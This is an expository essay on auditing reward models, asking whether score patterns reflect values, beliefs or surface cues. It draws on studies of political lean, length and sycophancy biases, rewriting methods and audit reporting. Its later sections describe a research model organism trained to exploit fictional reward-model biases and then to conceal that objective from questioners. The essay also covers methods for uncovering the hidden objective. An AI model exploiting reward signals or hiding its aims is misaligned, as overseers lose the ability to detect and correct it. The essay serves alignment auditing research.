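Language models' choices also change with the setting. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. The models chose between countries, for example on which has the more interesting culture, and between outcomes of the kind Mazeika and colleagues had used. They answered either the bare question or the same question while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For countries, 37 percent of the comparisons between two settings showed a significant shift, and the setting mattered far more than paraphrasing or random variation in sampling. The broad order of outcomes across categories stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47.

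All five models leaned further towards the countries of the Global North under the bare question than they did on average across the settings, so the bare question wasn't a neutral test of their real preferences. The most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to the setting, and the smallest was the least sensitive. This is compatible with the finding that larger models have fewer cycles, because a model can rank the options without cycles in every setting and still rank them differently in each. A scalar reward model is the extreme case, because its scores give an order without cycles for every prompt but don't guarantee that any two prompts share the same order.

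Trhlik and colleagues conclude that such results are "context-conditioned measurements" and not fixed properties of a model. But we don't stop attributing opinions or values to people whenever their choices vary. Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that people's choices can form cycles, in which they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. According to Ford and colleagues' summary of later research, these cycles occur mostly among options of nearly equal value, and gross violations are rare once researchers allow for random error. This suggests that a reward model's reversals should count against an attribution mainly when the gap between its scores is wide. For example, the Llama-based model of 2025 scores "Freedom" only 0.11 above "LOVE", so we would learn little if a rewording put "LOVE" ahead.

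### How much each position can tolerate

Radical interpreters can accept many lapses but not general disorder. Davidson holds that we can recognise a mistake only in a subject that mostly succeeds. If most of a model's rankings changed with the wording, we could no longer tell what the words meant to it, and there would be no attitude left to call inconsistent. When a failure is isolated, these interpreters revise their interpretation before they blame the subject. They would take the loyalty result as a sign that they had misidentified the content of the model's attitude, much as the ferry scores that broke Jeffrey's rule suggested preferences about replies rather than ferries.

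On Dennett's criterion, the strength of an attribution depends on how much it shortens a full list of the model's choices. The Skywork model chose the stereotypical sentence in 64 percent of 242 gender pairs. Knowing this lean shortens the list of its choices by only about 13 of 242 bits, which is fewer bits than it takes to state the lean. With 10,000 similar pairs the saving would be over 500 bits, so the pattern may be real, but it is weak and supports only the claim that the model tends to choose the stereotypical sentence. INF-ORM-70B's preference for acceptable actions under the revised prompt is much stronger, because it shortens the list for 954 pairs to about 36 bits. A Dennettian therefore needs no fixed threshold of consistency. The attribution gets weaker as the exceptions multiply, and lapses when listing them takes as many bits as listing the choices themselves.

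A representationalist can accept much more inconsistency in the scores, as long as the internal state behind them is consistent. Suppose a probe separated acceptable from unacceptable actions equally well under both of the moral prompts, and only the path from the state it detected to the score differed. The erratic scores would then be like the answers of someone who knows the truth but keeps misunderstanding what we want. If the internal state appeared only under some wordings, a representationalist should give up the attribution, even if the scores stayed steady.

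On the proxy view, the raters set the standard for consistency. If people pick the same striking holiday when asked which they prefer and when asked which they would cancel, a reward model that predicts them well should score that holiday higher under both questions. A model whose scores reversed perfectly between the questions would be wrong. On this view, the scores can share any inconsistency the raters have, but inconsistent scores are an error where the raters would be consistent.

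### Narrow and general attributions

These positions differ less in practice if auditors match the claim to the range of prompts they tested. An attribution is partly a prediction, and a general one covers far more cases. If the claim is that a model ranks "love" above "freedom" as a one-word answer about the greatest thing, the ranking has to hold when that question is reworded, but the claim doesn't predict how the model will score answers about boarding schools. The broader claim that the model values love above freedom also has to hold when the question is negated and in full answers about emigration, marriage and work.

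If an auditor draws 54 questions at random from a well-defined range and the preference appears in all of them, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it fails in no more than about 5 percent of the questions in that range. The 54 questions that Christian and colleagues used in 2026 were systematic variations on a few phrasings, so even unanimous results would have supported a claim only about questions of that form. Adding another 500 variations would strengthen that claim but would not extend it to other kinds of questions.

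A claim that is false in general may be true when narrowed. "Opposes stereotypes" fails for the Skywork model, but "leans towards stereotypes about gender and jobs, and away from those about race and religion" fits its results. However, an auditor who added a condition for every exception would end up with "prefers 'freedom' to lower-case 'love' under these six wordings", which is only a record of the test. To be worth calling a value, even a narrow preference has to predict the scores of replies the auditor hasn't yet tried.

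## Telling a value from a belief or a surface cue

A preference that predicts the scores of new replies may still not be a value. Suppose a reward model reliably scores statements in favour of clean energy subsidies above statements against them. It may favour the subsidies. It may instead register supporters' claims as true, such as the claim that subsidies create jobs, and give high scores to whatever it registers as true. Or it may respond to wording, if supporters tend to write more confidently or use the word "not" less often. Rewording the statements exposes a cue that changes with the phrasing, but not one that accompanies the opinion however people express it.

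### Preferences and errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem arises more generally. They describe a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and must infer both p and R from it.

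Any reward function R can fit the behaviour if we choose the planner p to suit it. Suppose Ben takes the ferry every morning. He may want to take it and plan well, hate it and plan as badly as possible, or want nothing and take it by rote. Watching him for longer wouldn't tell us which is true, because all three accounts predict the same trips.

The natural response is to choose the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and they show that this doesn't help either. If −p is the planner that does with any wants what p would do with their opposites, then

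(−p)(−R) = p(R).

So every sensible account of Ben has a counterpart that gives him the opposite wants, fits equally well, and is longer by only two minus signs. The account on which he wants nothing is also about as short as any, because a program that describes his behaviour needs only a small addition to produce that account.

They argue less formally that the account most of us would accept is longer than these absurd ones, because it has to record the exact strength of every bias. This step is open to doubt, because the sensible account could be long and still be the shortest way to generate such complicated behaviour, as the laws of physics are complicated but may be the shortest description of what happens. The result about opposite wants doesn't depend on this step.

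People agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share "normative assumptions" about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't have learned these from observation alone. Lewis's principle of charity is an explicit assumption of this kind. The raters' choices that train a reward model are ambiguous in the same way. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that someone who ranks one answer above another may be expressing a deep commitment, a whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and that collecting more choices doesn't show which.

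### Four statements about subsidies

A scalar reward model doesn't act, but we can divide its scores in a similar way, into what the model favours and the rule that turns this into scores. Suppose a prompt asks for a statement about energy policy, and the model gives these scores:

- "Clean energy subsidies create jobs": 2.0
- "Clean energy subsidies do not create jobs": 0.5

The gap of 1.5 could mean that the model favours the subsidies, that it treats the claim about jobs as true, or that it takes off 1.5 points for the word "not". It could also mean that the model opposes the subsidies and gives high scores to what it opposes. Assuming that a high score expresses approval rules out this last explanation, but doesn't help us choose between the other three.

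Two more statements separate the wording from the content:

- "Clean energy subsidies destroy jobs": 1.6
- "Clean energy subsidies do not destroy jobs": 0.9

The statement that favours subsidies now scores 0.4 higher than the other, both when neither contains "not" (2.0 against 1.6) and when both do (0.9 against 0.5). Adding "not" lowers either statement's score by 1.1 points, so 1.1 of the original gap came from the negation and only 0.4 from the content.

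The remaining 0.4 could still reflect either a belief about jobs or a liking for subsidies, and testing more statements of this kind won't show which. An auditor could instead write a prompt saying that subsidies destroyed jobs in an invented country. The statement that subsidies destroyed jobs should then score higher if the 0.4 came from a belief, but the order should stay the same if it came from a liking for subsidies.

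Recommendations are harder to test than factual claims. If "The country should keep its subsidies" also loses points under the new prompt, the model may not value subsidies, or it may value employment and have accepted the new facts. Stalnaker's definition of desire refers to the subject's beliefs, so under that definition we need some idea of what a model believes before we can work out what it wants.

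### Reward models trained only on truth

An experiment in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) shows how hard it is to separate these explanations in practice. Developers often train for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so when a model leans left, it is hard to tell which aim is responsible. Fulay and colleagues therefore trained reward models for truthfulness alone.

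In one study, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of political statements. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, similar in style and length. Three public reward models of the time, trained on ordinary human preferences, all scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

"On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models" describes twelve reward models, made by training Pythia base models of three sizes (160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters) separately on four datasets. TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit false answers, FEVER contains claims based on Wikipedia, SciQ contains science questions, and the fourth dataset contains about 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. Each training example paired a true statement with a false one. Eleven of the twelve models scored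 left-leaning political statements higher on average than right-leaning ones, and larger models usually leaned further left.

Fulay and colleagues checked the training data for political opinions by searching for keywords and reading the matches. They found political content in about 2 percent of TruthfulQA and less than 1 percent of each of the other datasets. They removed it before training the 12 combinations, so explicit political examples in those datasets can't account for the result. But the filtering couldn't remove what the base models had already learned. Pythia's pretraining text included political writing, and training on truth may have strengthened associations learned from it.

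A second control tested whether style could explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contain "not" more often, a model could learn to penalise the word and seem to lean left. Fulay and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same truth data, using only single words and sequences of two or three words, and applied it to the political statements. On the dataset written by GPT-4 and Gemini, the classifier leaned the same way as the reward models, so wording is the most likely explanation there. On the other three datasets, the classifier's results had no clear relation to those of the reward models.

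This makes simple verbal cues an unlikely explanation for those three datasets, but it doesn't exclude subtler ones. A pretrained network may detect a measured tone, which a classifier that counts short phrases can't. Science questions and political slogans presumably also share few distinctive phrases that the classifier could use.

The political statements may not have been perfectly matched either. A small Gemma model gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones an average probability of only 0.65 of being conservative. Some of the right-leaning statements expressed conservative views in a style more typical of the left. GPT-3.5 checked a sample of 300 pairs and classified nearly all of them as intended.

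### Belief, value or artefact?

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) cites this experiment to support a belief reading. An honest model accepts the scientific consensus on topics such as climate change and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. Training for truth would then produce a left lean without giving the model any political values.

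The results by topic fit this account poorly. Fulay and colleagues estimated a main effect of political lean and an adjustment for each topic, which add up to the lean on that topic. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements score higher. For the models trained on truth, the main effect was −0.050 and the adjustment for climate change was −0.016, too small to distinguish from zero. The lean on climate change was therefore an ordinary −0.066, even though scientific consensus should matter most on that topic. The lean was larger for labour unions, at −0.232, and for LGBTQ+ rights, at −0.124, a topic on which many of the statements concern what the law should be.

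Right-leaning statements scored higher on both taxation, where the total was +0.031, and the death penalty, where it was +0.151. The models could have formed unusual beliefs about unions and executions, but then the scientific consensus would not explain the lean.

The results on taxation are also hard to explain as the product of values. A general left-wing outlook should extend to taxes, yet the three public reward models also favoured the right-leaning statements there, by 0.125. We could attribute narrower values to the models, for unions and against taxes, but it is unclear how they could have learned these from questions about science. The values would have to come from the base model. Hagendorff also argues that training for harmlessness builds in progressive moral concerns such as fairness and avoiding harm. That could help explain the results for the public reward models, but not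 for the ones trained only on true and false statements.

The artefact reading is most convincing for the dataset that language models wrote, which accounts for three of the 12 combinations. It could also explain the others, including the reversal on taxation, if right-leaning statements about tax read more like assertions of fact. Fulay and colleagues accept that their models may have learned quirks of the datasets instead of truth. But nobody has identified such an artefact, so this reading yields few predictions, and the case for it rests mainly on the weaknesses of the other two readings.

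The experiment therefore supports the claim that these reward models usually scored left-leaning statements higher, but not that they had left-wing values. Training the same base models on randomly assigned labels would show how much of the lean they already had. Scoring factual claims separately from recommendations would test whether the lean reflects beliefs, since beliefs would more naturally produce a lean on "Clean energy creates jobs" than on "Gay couples should have equal rights".

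Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on newer reward models, although parts of the pattern recur in language models. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers with the positions of German parties and found a bias towards left-leaning parties, strongest in larger models. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people rated chatbots' answers on political issues. Liberals approved of the default answers from GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama more than conservatives did, but this was not true of Grok's answers. On some issues, including school vouchers, conservatives approved of most models' answers more than liberals did.

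A political lean may not be a fixed attitude, even when it replicates. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reproduced the left lean in six language models, then presented the person asking as a conservative Republican. Their answers moved right, and the models that leaned furthest left by default moved most. The paper takes this as a sign that models accommodate their audience, although a model that starts further left also has more room to move right.

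Examining a model's internals doesn't automatically separate its beliefs from its values. Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, trained one set of probes on Llama 3.1 8B to tell true statements from false ones and another to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, using only uncontroversial examples. On controversial topics, the results from both sets tended to match liberal views by default. One truth probe gave liberal claims a median 86 percent probability of being true. When the prompt told the model to respond as a conservative Republican, the median fell well below 50 percent, although the same probe still accurately classified ordinary facts on topics like films and geography. A truth probe can therefore follow the model's current political role on disputed questions. A reward model has no such role unless its prompt gives it one, but truth probes in reward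 models could have the same weakness.

### Surface cues in strong reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for biases in five reward models. Three from Skywork and one from the Allen Institute for AI were close to the state of the art, and the fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa. Most of the tests used questions with known answers, so the researchers could tell when a surface cue affected a model's score more than correctness did.

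One test for length bias compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with short correct answers, averaging 171 words, and long correct answers, averaging 477. The DeBERTa model chose the correct answer much more often when it was long. Some newer models had the opposite bias and chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

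All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" reduced accuracy by 22.6 percent on average, and the models preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant one. The position of an answer in a list affected the scores too.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that each reward model had answered correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favored the user's wrong answer between 24 and 63 percent of the time. Their style test measured how typical each reply was of one language model's writing, compared with that of nine others. The correlation between this typicality and the reward models' scores was weak on average (about 0.1), but it was 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some pairings of reward model and language model.

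They then tried to remove the biases by editing the final internal state h, from which the head computes the score. For doubt, they averaged h over hesitant answers, subtracted its average over direct answers and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction d, and the correction removes the part of h that lies along it:

h_new = h − (d · h) d.

Suppose h is (3, 4), d is (1, 0) and the head's weights are (0.5, 0.25), which gives a score of 2.5. The correction changes h to (0, 4) and lowers the score to 1.0, removing the entire 1.5 that the first number contributed.

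This simple correction reduced the biases for length and doubt in all five models, and the bias for position in three. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between length and score on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Applying the corrections together lowered the models' average accuracy on that benchmark only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The correction failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. Fein and colleagues classify sensitivity to style as similarly resistant.

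An auditor can use this method to test whether an apparent political preference is an artefact of surface cues. If left-leaning statements lose their advantage once the directions for length and doubt are removed, the advantage probably came from those cues. If they keep it, the auditor has ruled out only cues that lie along those directions. Even if something is easy to remove, it may not have been only a surface cue, because a genuine preference for freedom could also lie along a single direction.

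Sycophancy is ambiguous in the same way as the political lean. A reward model that sides with a mistaken user may favour agreement for its own sake, or it may treat the user's answer as evidence, as an unsure person would. Preferring the correct answer when the user suggests none doesn't show how confident the model was. If it favours agreement for its own sake, it should side with users just as often when they say they are guessing.

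### Rewriting one attribute at a time

A more direct approach is to change one attribute of a reply, keep the rest the same, and see how the score changes. The average change is the attribute's causal effect. Comparing existing replies doesn't measure this, because attributes occur together. If angry film reviews contain more typing errors than happy ones, a reward model that penalizes only the errors will seem to penalize anger.

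Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and it tends to change more than they asked. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to start differently. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. The reward model scored one review −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after, so the initial vowel seemed to lower its score by two points.

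Their solution is to rewrite the review a second time, so that it starts with a vowel again, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite also scored −5.6. GPT-4o had corrected the errors in both, so the difference was zero, as it should be. With this method, the estimated effect of the vowel stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the estimate from single rewrites got steadily worse.

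Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average if the rewriter's unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to the effects of everything else. When they applied the method to leading reward models, length affected scores much less than a plain comparison of long and short replies suggested.

Rewriting political statements could easily break the first assumption. A language model might produce fluent prose when it turns a conservative statement into a liberal one, but add qualifications when it does the reverse. The side effects would then differ between the two versions, so they wouldn't cancel. To check for this, an auditor could ask people who haven't seen the scores to compare the versions for fluency and hedging.

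In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used rewriting to test plain-language explanations of a reward model's scores. They trained a language model to compare two replies and suggest which behaviours the reward model had rewarded. For each suggestion, a rewriter added the behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removed it from the higher-scoring one. If the suggestion was right, the first change should raise the score and the second should lower it. A rewriter that also tidied the prose could raise the score both times, which would help the first test pass by accident but make the second harder to pass. Passing both tests is therefore better evidence for an explanation than passing one.

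Most explanations failed. Those from GPT-4o passed both tests 35 to 38 percent of the time, depending on the reward model, and those from explainers that He and colleagues trained on the results of such tests passed 38 to 48 percent of the time. Some failures may reflect poor rewriting, but "it values freedom" is also a plausible explanation devised after seeing the scores, and an auditor shouldn't expect it to do better without testing it.

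### What the causal effect leaves open

Suppose double rewriting shows that making statements more left-leaning raises a reward model's scores by 0.4 on average. Tidier prose no longer explains the difference, but a belief still could. A rewriter can't make "Clean energy subsidies create jobs" right-leaning without also changing its claim about jobs, and the second rewrite changes both back. The 0.4 is therefore the combined effect of the political lean and the factual claim.

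Restricting the test to recommendations, such as whether the state should subsidise clean energy, removes most of the factual claims, but the model may have beliefs about what is good as well as about matters such as jobs. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), which examines whether language models have anything like pleasant or unpleasant states, lists beliefs about something's value separately from desires. A reward model could represent equality as something most people consider good, and score praise of it highly because it scores accurate statements highly. Rewriting would give the same result in that case as it would if the model favoured equality itself.

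Flipping the model's internal tag for truth, if it has one, might separate these cases. If much of the 0.4 disappeared, that would be evidence that it reflected a belief, provided the tag tracked truth. The outputs of the probes that Kozlowski and colleagues studied matched liberal positions on disputed questions, so a direction labelled "truth" might also track political approval. Before relying on it, the investigator should check that it responds as strongly to well-established facts that are awkward for the left as to those that are awkward for the right.

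## What an alignment audit may conclude

Auditors usually have to report on a reward model before anyone knows whether its scores reflect a value, a belief or a surface cue. They can still reach useful conclusions if they limit each one to what the evidence supports.

### Five claims an auditor might make

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|
| These items scored higher | The prompts, the replies and the gaps between scores within each prompt | Looking further |
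| The pattern survives rewording | Paraphrased and negated questions, and fresh prompts of the same kind | Describing the scores for that kind of prompt |
| This attribute causes the pattern | Pairs of replies that differ only in the attribute | Repairing the preference data |
| A policy trained on these scores will shift this way | A trial training run and a comparison run | Choosing a base model, or withholding the reward model |
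| The model holds this value | Correct predictions on new topics, better than rival explanations give, plus any inner states or actions that one's theory of attitudes requires | Decisions about the model's own interests, if it has any |

The claims get stronger down the table, but a stronger claim doesn't always follow from a weaker one. For example, a reward model may give high scores to praise of freedom without affecting a policy that never writes any, because training can only reinforce what the policy sometimes writes.

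Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, also measure an attribute's causal effect on the reward model's score by rewriting replies. They repeat the final measurements with rewriters from three companies, so that one rewriter's habits are less likely to explain the result. They call an attribute a bias if it raises the score on average and a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually prefers the version without it.

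The same study shows why a report has to specify the kind of prompt. Putting a reply into list form changed the score from Skywork-V2-8B, a leading reward model, by an average of only 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts, but added 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. The claim that Skywork-V2-8B prefers lists would therefore be wrong for most chatbot requests.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes an experiment that could test the claim about training. It uses a reward model with adjustable coefficients. For each setting, the reward model picks the best response to each prompt from a pool of candidates, and the experimenters train a separate policy on its picks. The rest of the training data stays the same, so the datasets differ only in what the reward model selected.

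### Decisions that need the strongest claim

Developers can make most of their decisions without knowing whether a reward model holds a value. A developer choosing between Gemma and Llama as a base model needs to know how the resulting scores differ and whether the difference affects the chatbot. Christian and colleagues measured how the scores differ for words about agency and communion. If the difference does affect the chatbot, the developer has the same reason to prefer one base model whether the reward model values communion or merely gives high scores to words about it.

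To repair preference data, a developer needs to know which attribute is causing the problem and which comparisons lead the model to reward it. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) notes that raters only mildly favour longer replies, while reward models trained on their choices strongly link length to reward. It measures how the trained model would respond if particular comparisons counted for more or less, then reweights the data to reduce the bias, a procedure that does not depend on the model liking long replies.

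OpenAI had to decide whether to withdraw a reward signal after its chatbots began to mention goblins. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. The reward signal was meant to pick out good answers but had accidentally given higher scores to creature metaphors, and the metaphors spread beyond the Nerdy personality during training.

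OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the personality, removed the "goblin-affine reward signal" and filtered creature words out of training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI needed to know what the signal rewarded and how this affected the chatbots, but not whether anything in the training process liked goblins.

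The strongest claim, that a reward model has a mind, could matter to a developer wondering whether deleting the model would harm it. A developer deciding whether to trust a generative judge mainly needs to predict its verdicts, and can do so without deciding whether it has a mind, even if the judge changes its verdicts to protect the replies it favours.

### From raw scores to an audit sentence

Suppose an auditor suspects that a reward model favours advice to live near one's relatives. The auditor writes 200 prompts in which a user must choose between a job in their home town, where their relatives live, and a better-paid job in another city. Two replies to each prompt are identical except for the job they recommend. The first four prompts give these scores:

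| Prompt | Home-town job | Job in the other city | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Welder | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.8 |
| Teacher | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.3 |
| Accountant | 6.0 | 5.1 | 0.9 |

Only the gaps are comparable across prompts because of the free constant. These four gaps average 0.65. Suppose the average over all 200 prompts is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The standard error is then 1.5/√200, or about 0.11, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 0.8. The auditor can report that advice to take the home-town job scored higher on average.

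Reward models score on very different scales, so readers also need to know whether a lean of 0.6 is large for this model. Suppose its scores for a better and a worse reply usually differ by 3 points, which makes the lean a fifth of that gap. Suppose also that the lean stays between 0.5 and 0.7 under five rewordings and reverses when the prompt asks which job would be the worse choice.

The home-town job also doesn't involve moving, so the model may simply favour caution. To check, the auditor changes the prompt so that the relatives live in the other city, and keeps the replies the same. The home-town job scored 0.6 higher before the change, and now the job in the other city scores 0.2 higher. On average, the job near the relatives scores (0.6 + 0.2)/2 = 0.4 higher. The remaining 0.2 of the original gap favours the home-town job wherever the relatives live.

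Finally, the auditor trains two small policies from the same starting model, one on the original scores and one on scores corrected for the 0.4 lean. On new prompts of the same kind, the first recommends the job near the relatives 61 percent of the time and the second 52 percent.

An audit report could conclude: "On 200 prompts about choosing between two jobs, this reward model scored advice to take the job near the user's relatives 0.4 points higher on average. A small policy trained on its scores gave that advice in 61 percent of replies, compared with 52 percent after we corrected the scores." The report should add that the usual score gap is 3 points and that the audit covered no other family matters. Saying that the reward model "holds traditional family values and will pass them on to users" would overstate these findings, because such values include views about marriage and children,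 which the auditor never tested, and the trial measured the small policy's advice, not its effect on users.

Audits can overstate real results in the same way. When users asked about plausible but fictitious events, adding invented details to the reply raised the score Skywork-V2-8B gave it by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred the version with those details only about 16 percent of the time. It would be a poor summary to say that Skywork-V2-8B values dishonesty, because the reward model may not detect that the details are false, and specific details usually do make an answer better.

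### How audits go wrong

Auditors who test many possible biases will find some by chance. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy had an AI system propose and refine candidates across 20 topics, and 17 candidates passed a strict statistical test and a check by hand. Only ten of the 17 held up on fresh prompts. For four of the seven failures, the reward model's lean was no longer statistically significant. For the other three, the lean remained, but the judge no longer clearly objected to the attribute.

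An audit can also repeatedly report the same spurious bias. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for owls in one small language model and for the soft drink Fanta in another. An AI auditor questioned each model in 30 separate sessions. It identified the owl preference in 37 percent of sessions and the Fanta preference in 33 percent. In about a quarter of sessions across both models, it reported a "pro-nuclear-energy" bias that nobody had planted, and in about 60 percent of those cases it reported nothing else.

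If sessions are independent and a finding appears in a quarter of them, the chance that it appears at least once in 30 sessions is more than 99.9 percent. Talaei and colleagues therefore count how many sessions agree instead of reporting anything found in a single session. That is sensible, but the nuclear finding recurred almost as often as the planted preferences, so counting alone would barely have distinguished them. The auditor's instructions may have made this problem worse, because they described the model as having a hidden bias and the auditor's job as uncovering it.

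Running the same audit on the unmodified model would help. If the nuclear finding appeared there too, the planting couldn't have caused it. The finding might still be true, since a model can favour nuclear power without anyone having intended it. A second auditor built on a different language model could show whether the lean belonged to the model or to the first auditor. Talaei and colleagues address the problem by training a small add-on that makes the unmodified model imitate the suspect one. The add-on can't copy everything, so it mainly copies the strongest difference. This method raised detection to 70 percent for owls and 100 percent for Fanta.

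Labels inside a reward model can also mislead auditors. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents ArmoRM, which was designed to be easier to interpret than an ordinary scalar model. It has 19 heads, each predicting one kind of rating, such as helpfulness, honesty or verbosity. Another network uses the prompt to set the weight of each rating in the final score.

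An informal analysis posted online tested whether each of the 19 heads gave its higher rating to the reply that people preferred. Only one head passed on 800 pairs from a general collection of human preferences, but 17 passed on RewardBench and 18 on a dataset from NVIDIA. An auditor could therefore have called the same heads nearly useless or nearly all sound, depending on the dataset.

The analysis describes one head as predicting preferences above chance on the general collection, but its pass mark was 65 percent. A head that agreed with people on 61 percent of the 800 pairs failed, although that is well above chance. Agreement with people's overall preferences is also the wrong test of whether a label is accurate, because a perfect verbosity head would rate the more verbose reply higher even when people preferred the shorter one. On pairs chosen to differ mainly in verbosity, the verbosity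 head picked the more verbose reply 95 percent of the time.

The labels are doubtful. "Engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness" appear in the analysis but not among the 19 ratings that Wang, Xiong and colleagues list. The one head that passed on the general collection was labelled "readability", but ArmoRM's only readability rating is for computer code. Mislabelling wouldn't change the number of heads that passed, but it could invalidate conclusions about a particular head. Even a correctly labelled honesty head wouldn't show that ArmoRM rewards honesty on a given prompt, because the other network might give that rating almost no weight.

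### The auditing game

An auditor can also confuse what a chatbot's reward model favours with what the chatbot has learned about reward models. In 2025 Anthropic researchers ran a game in which four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective, and not all the teams uncovered it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025).

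The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models favour recipes that include chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there, and Spanish answers that contain a colour word. Next, they sampled several answers to each prompt, scored each answer by how many of the biases it exploited, and trained the model to favour high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones. They left five biases out of this stage. Finally, they trained the model to hide its objective when questioned.

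The game separates what a reward model favours, what a policy believes it favours, and what the policy wants. The documents were fiction, so they are not evidence that any reward model trained on human choices favours chocolate in recipes. The scoring rule in the second stage rewarded chocolate, but never the five biases the researchers had held back.

The policy nevertheless behaved as if it believed the documents. Before it learned to conceal its objective, it told a questioner that reward models like answers that end with film recommendations, and cited a fictitious Oxford study from the documents.

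The held-back biases provide the evidence about the policy's goal. The second stage made the policy exploit these more often too, although no score had ever rewarded it for putting a colour word into a Spanish answer. The simplest explanation is that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models favour. When the researchers trained the policy only to imitate high-scoring answers, it had read the same documents but didn't extend its behaviour to the held-back biases, so the belief alone wasn't enough to produce this effect.

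If a chatbot keeps adding chocolate to recipes, an auditor can't conclude that its reward model favours chocolate, because the chatbot may be acting on a false belief about what the reward model favours. A chatbot can also pick up a reward model's bias without believing anything about reward models, and ChatGPT's mentions of goblins can be explained this way. To find out what a reward model favours, the auditor has to score replies with it.

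Later researchers have recovered many of the 52 biases, although questioning alone doesn't work well. Sheshadri and colleagues found that confessions fell almost to zero after the concealment training, and *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that the model admits to exploiting reward models 0 percent of the time by default. *Did you lie?* (2026) adds that even without a hidden objective, Llama 3.3 70B's answers about itself are often too unreliable for a real audit.

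Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama and trained a single add-on that made each copy describe its own. With this add-on, the model from the game described 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without it. One of the 16 was a bias that the second stage had left out. The model's descriptions never mentioned trying to get high scores from reward models. The add-on also has a high false-positive rate, and often describes behaviours from its own training that the model it is attached to doesn't have.

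In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) gave the trained model and the original Llama the same ordinary web text instead of questioning the model. They then looked for tokens that the trained model consistently made more likely. "Chocolate", "decimal" and the programming language "Kotlin" were near the top of the list, which pointed to at least a third of the biases. With Spanish and multilingual text, colour words also appeared.

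But Kocher and colleagues could compare their tokens with the list of known biases. An auditor without that list would see "chocolate" and have to guess why it was there. The method also doesn't easily distinguish a belief from an aim, because reading many documents about chocolate could make the word more likely in a model that had no interest in pleasing reward models. Comparing the token lists after each stage of training might show which tokens came from the documents and which came from later training.

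### Attitude words in reports

The game also shows why attitude words are useful. "The policy wants to please reward models" is shorter than a list of 52 habits, and it correctly predicts behaviour that nobody trained directly. "This reward model values closeness to family" could be useful in the same way if it predicted scores on care homes and boarding schools as well as jobs. If a report only listed score gaps, readers might have to make that generalisation themselves and might do it badly.

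Words like "values" can suggest things that the auditor hasn't found. "Values" suggests that one tendency lies behind many results, when advice about jobs and advice about marriage may score highly for unrelated reasons. It can also suggest that the reward model is trying to change the chatbot, and it can draw attention away from the people who chose the base model, the raters and the data. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, write that reward models "can learn behaviors we do not fully understand", which is better wording because it mentions the developer as well as the model.

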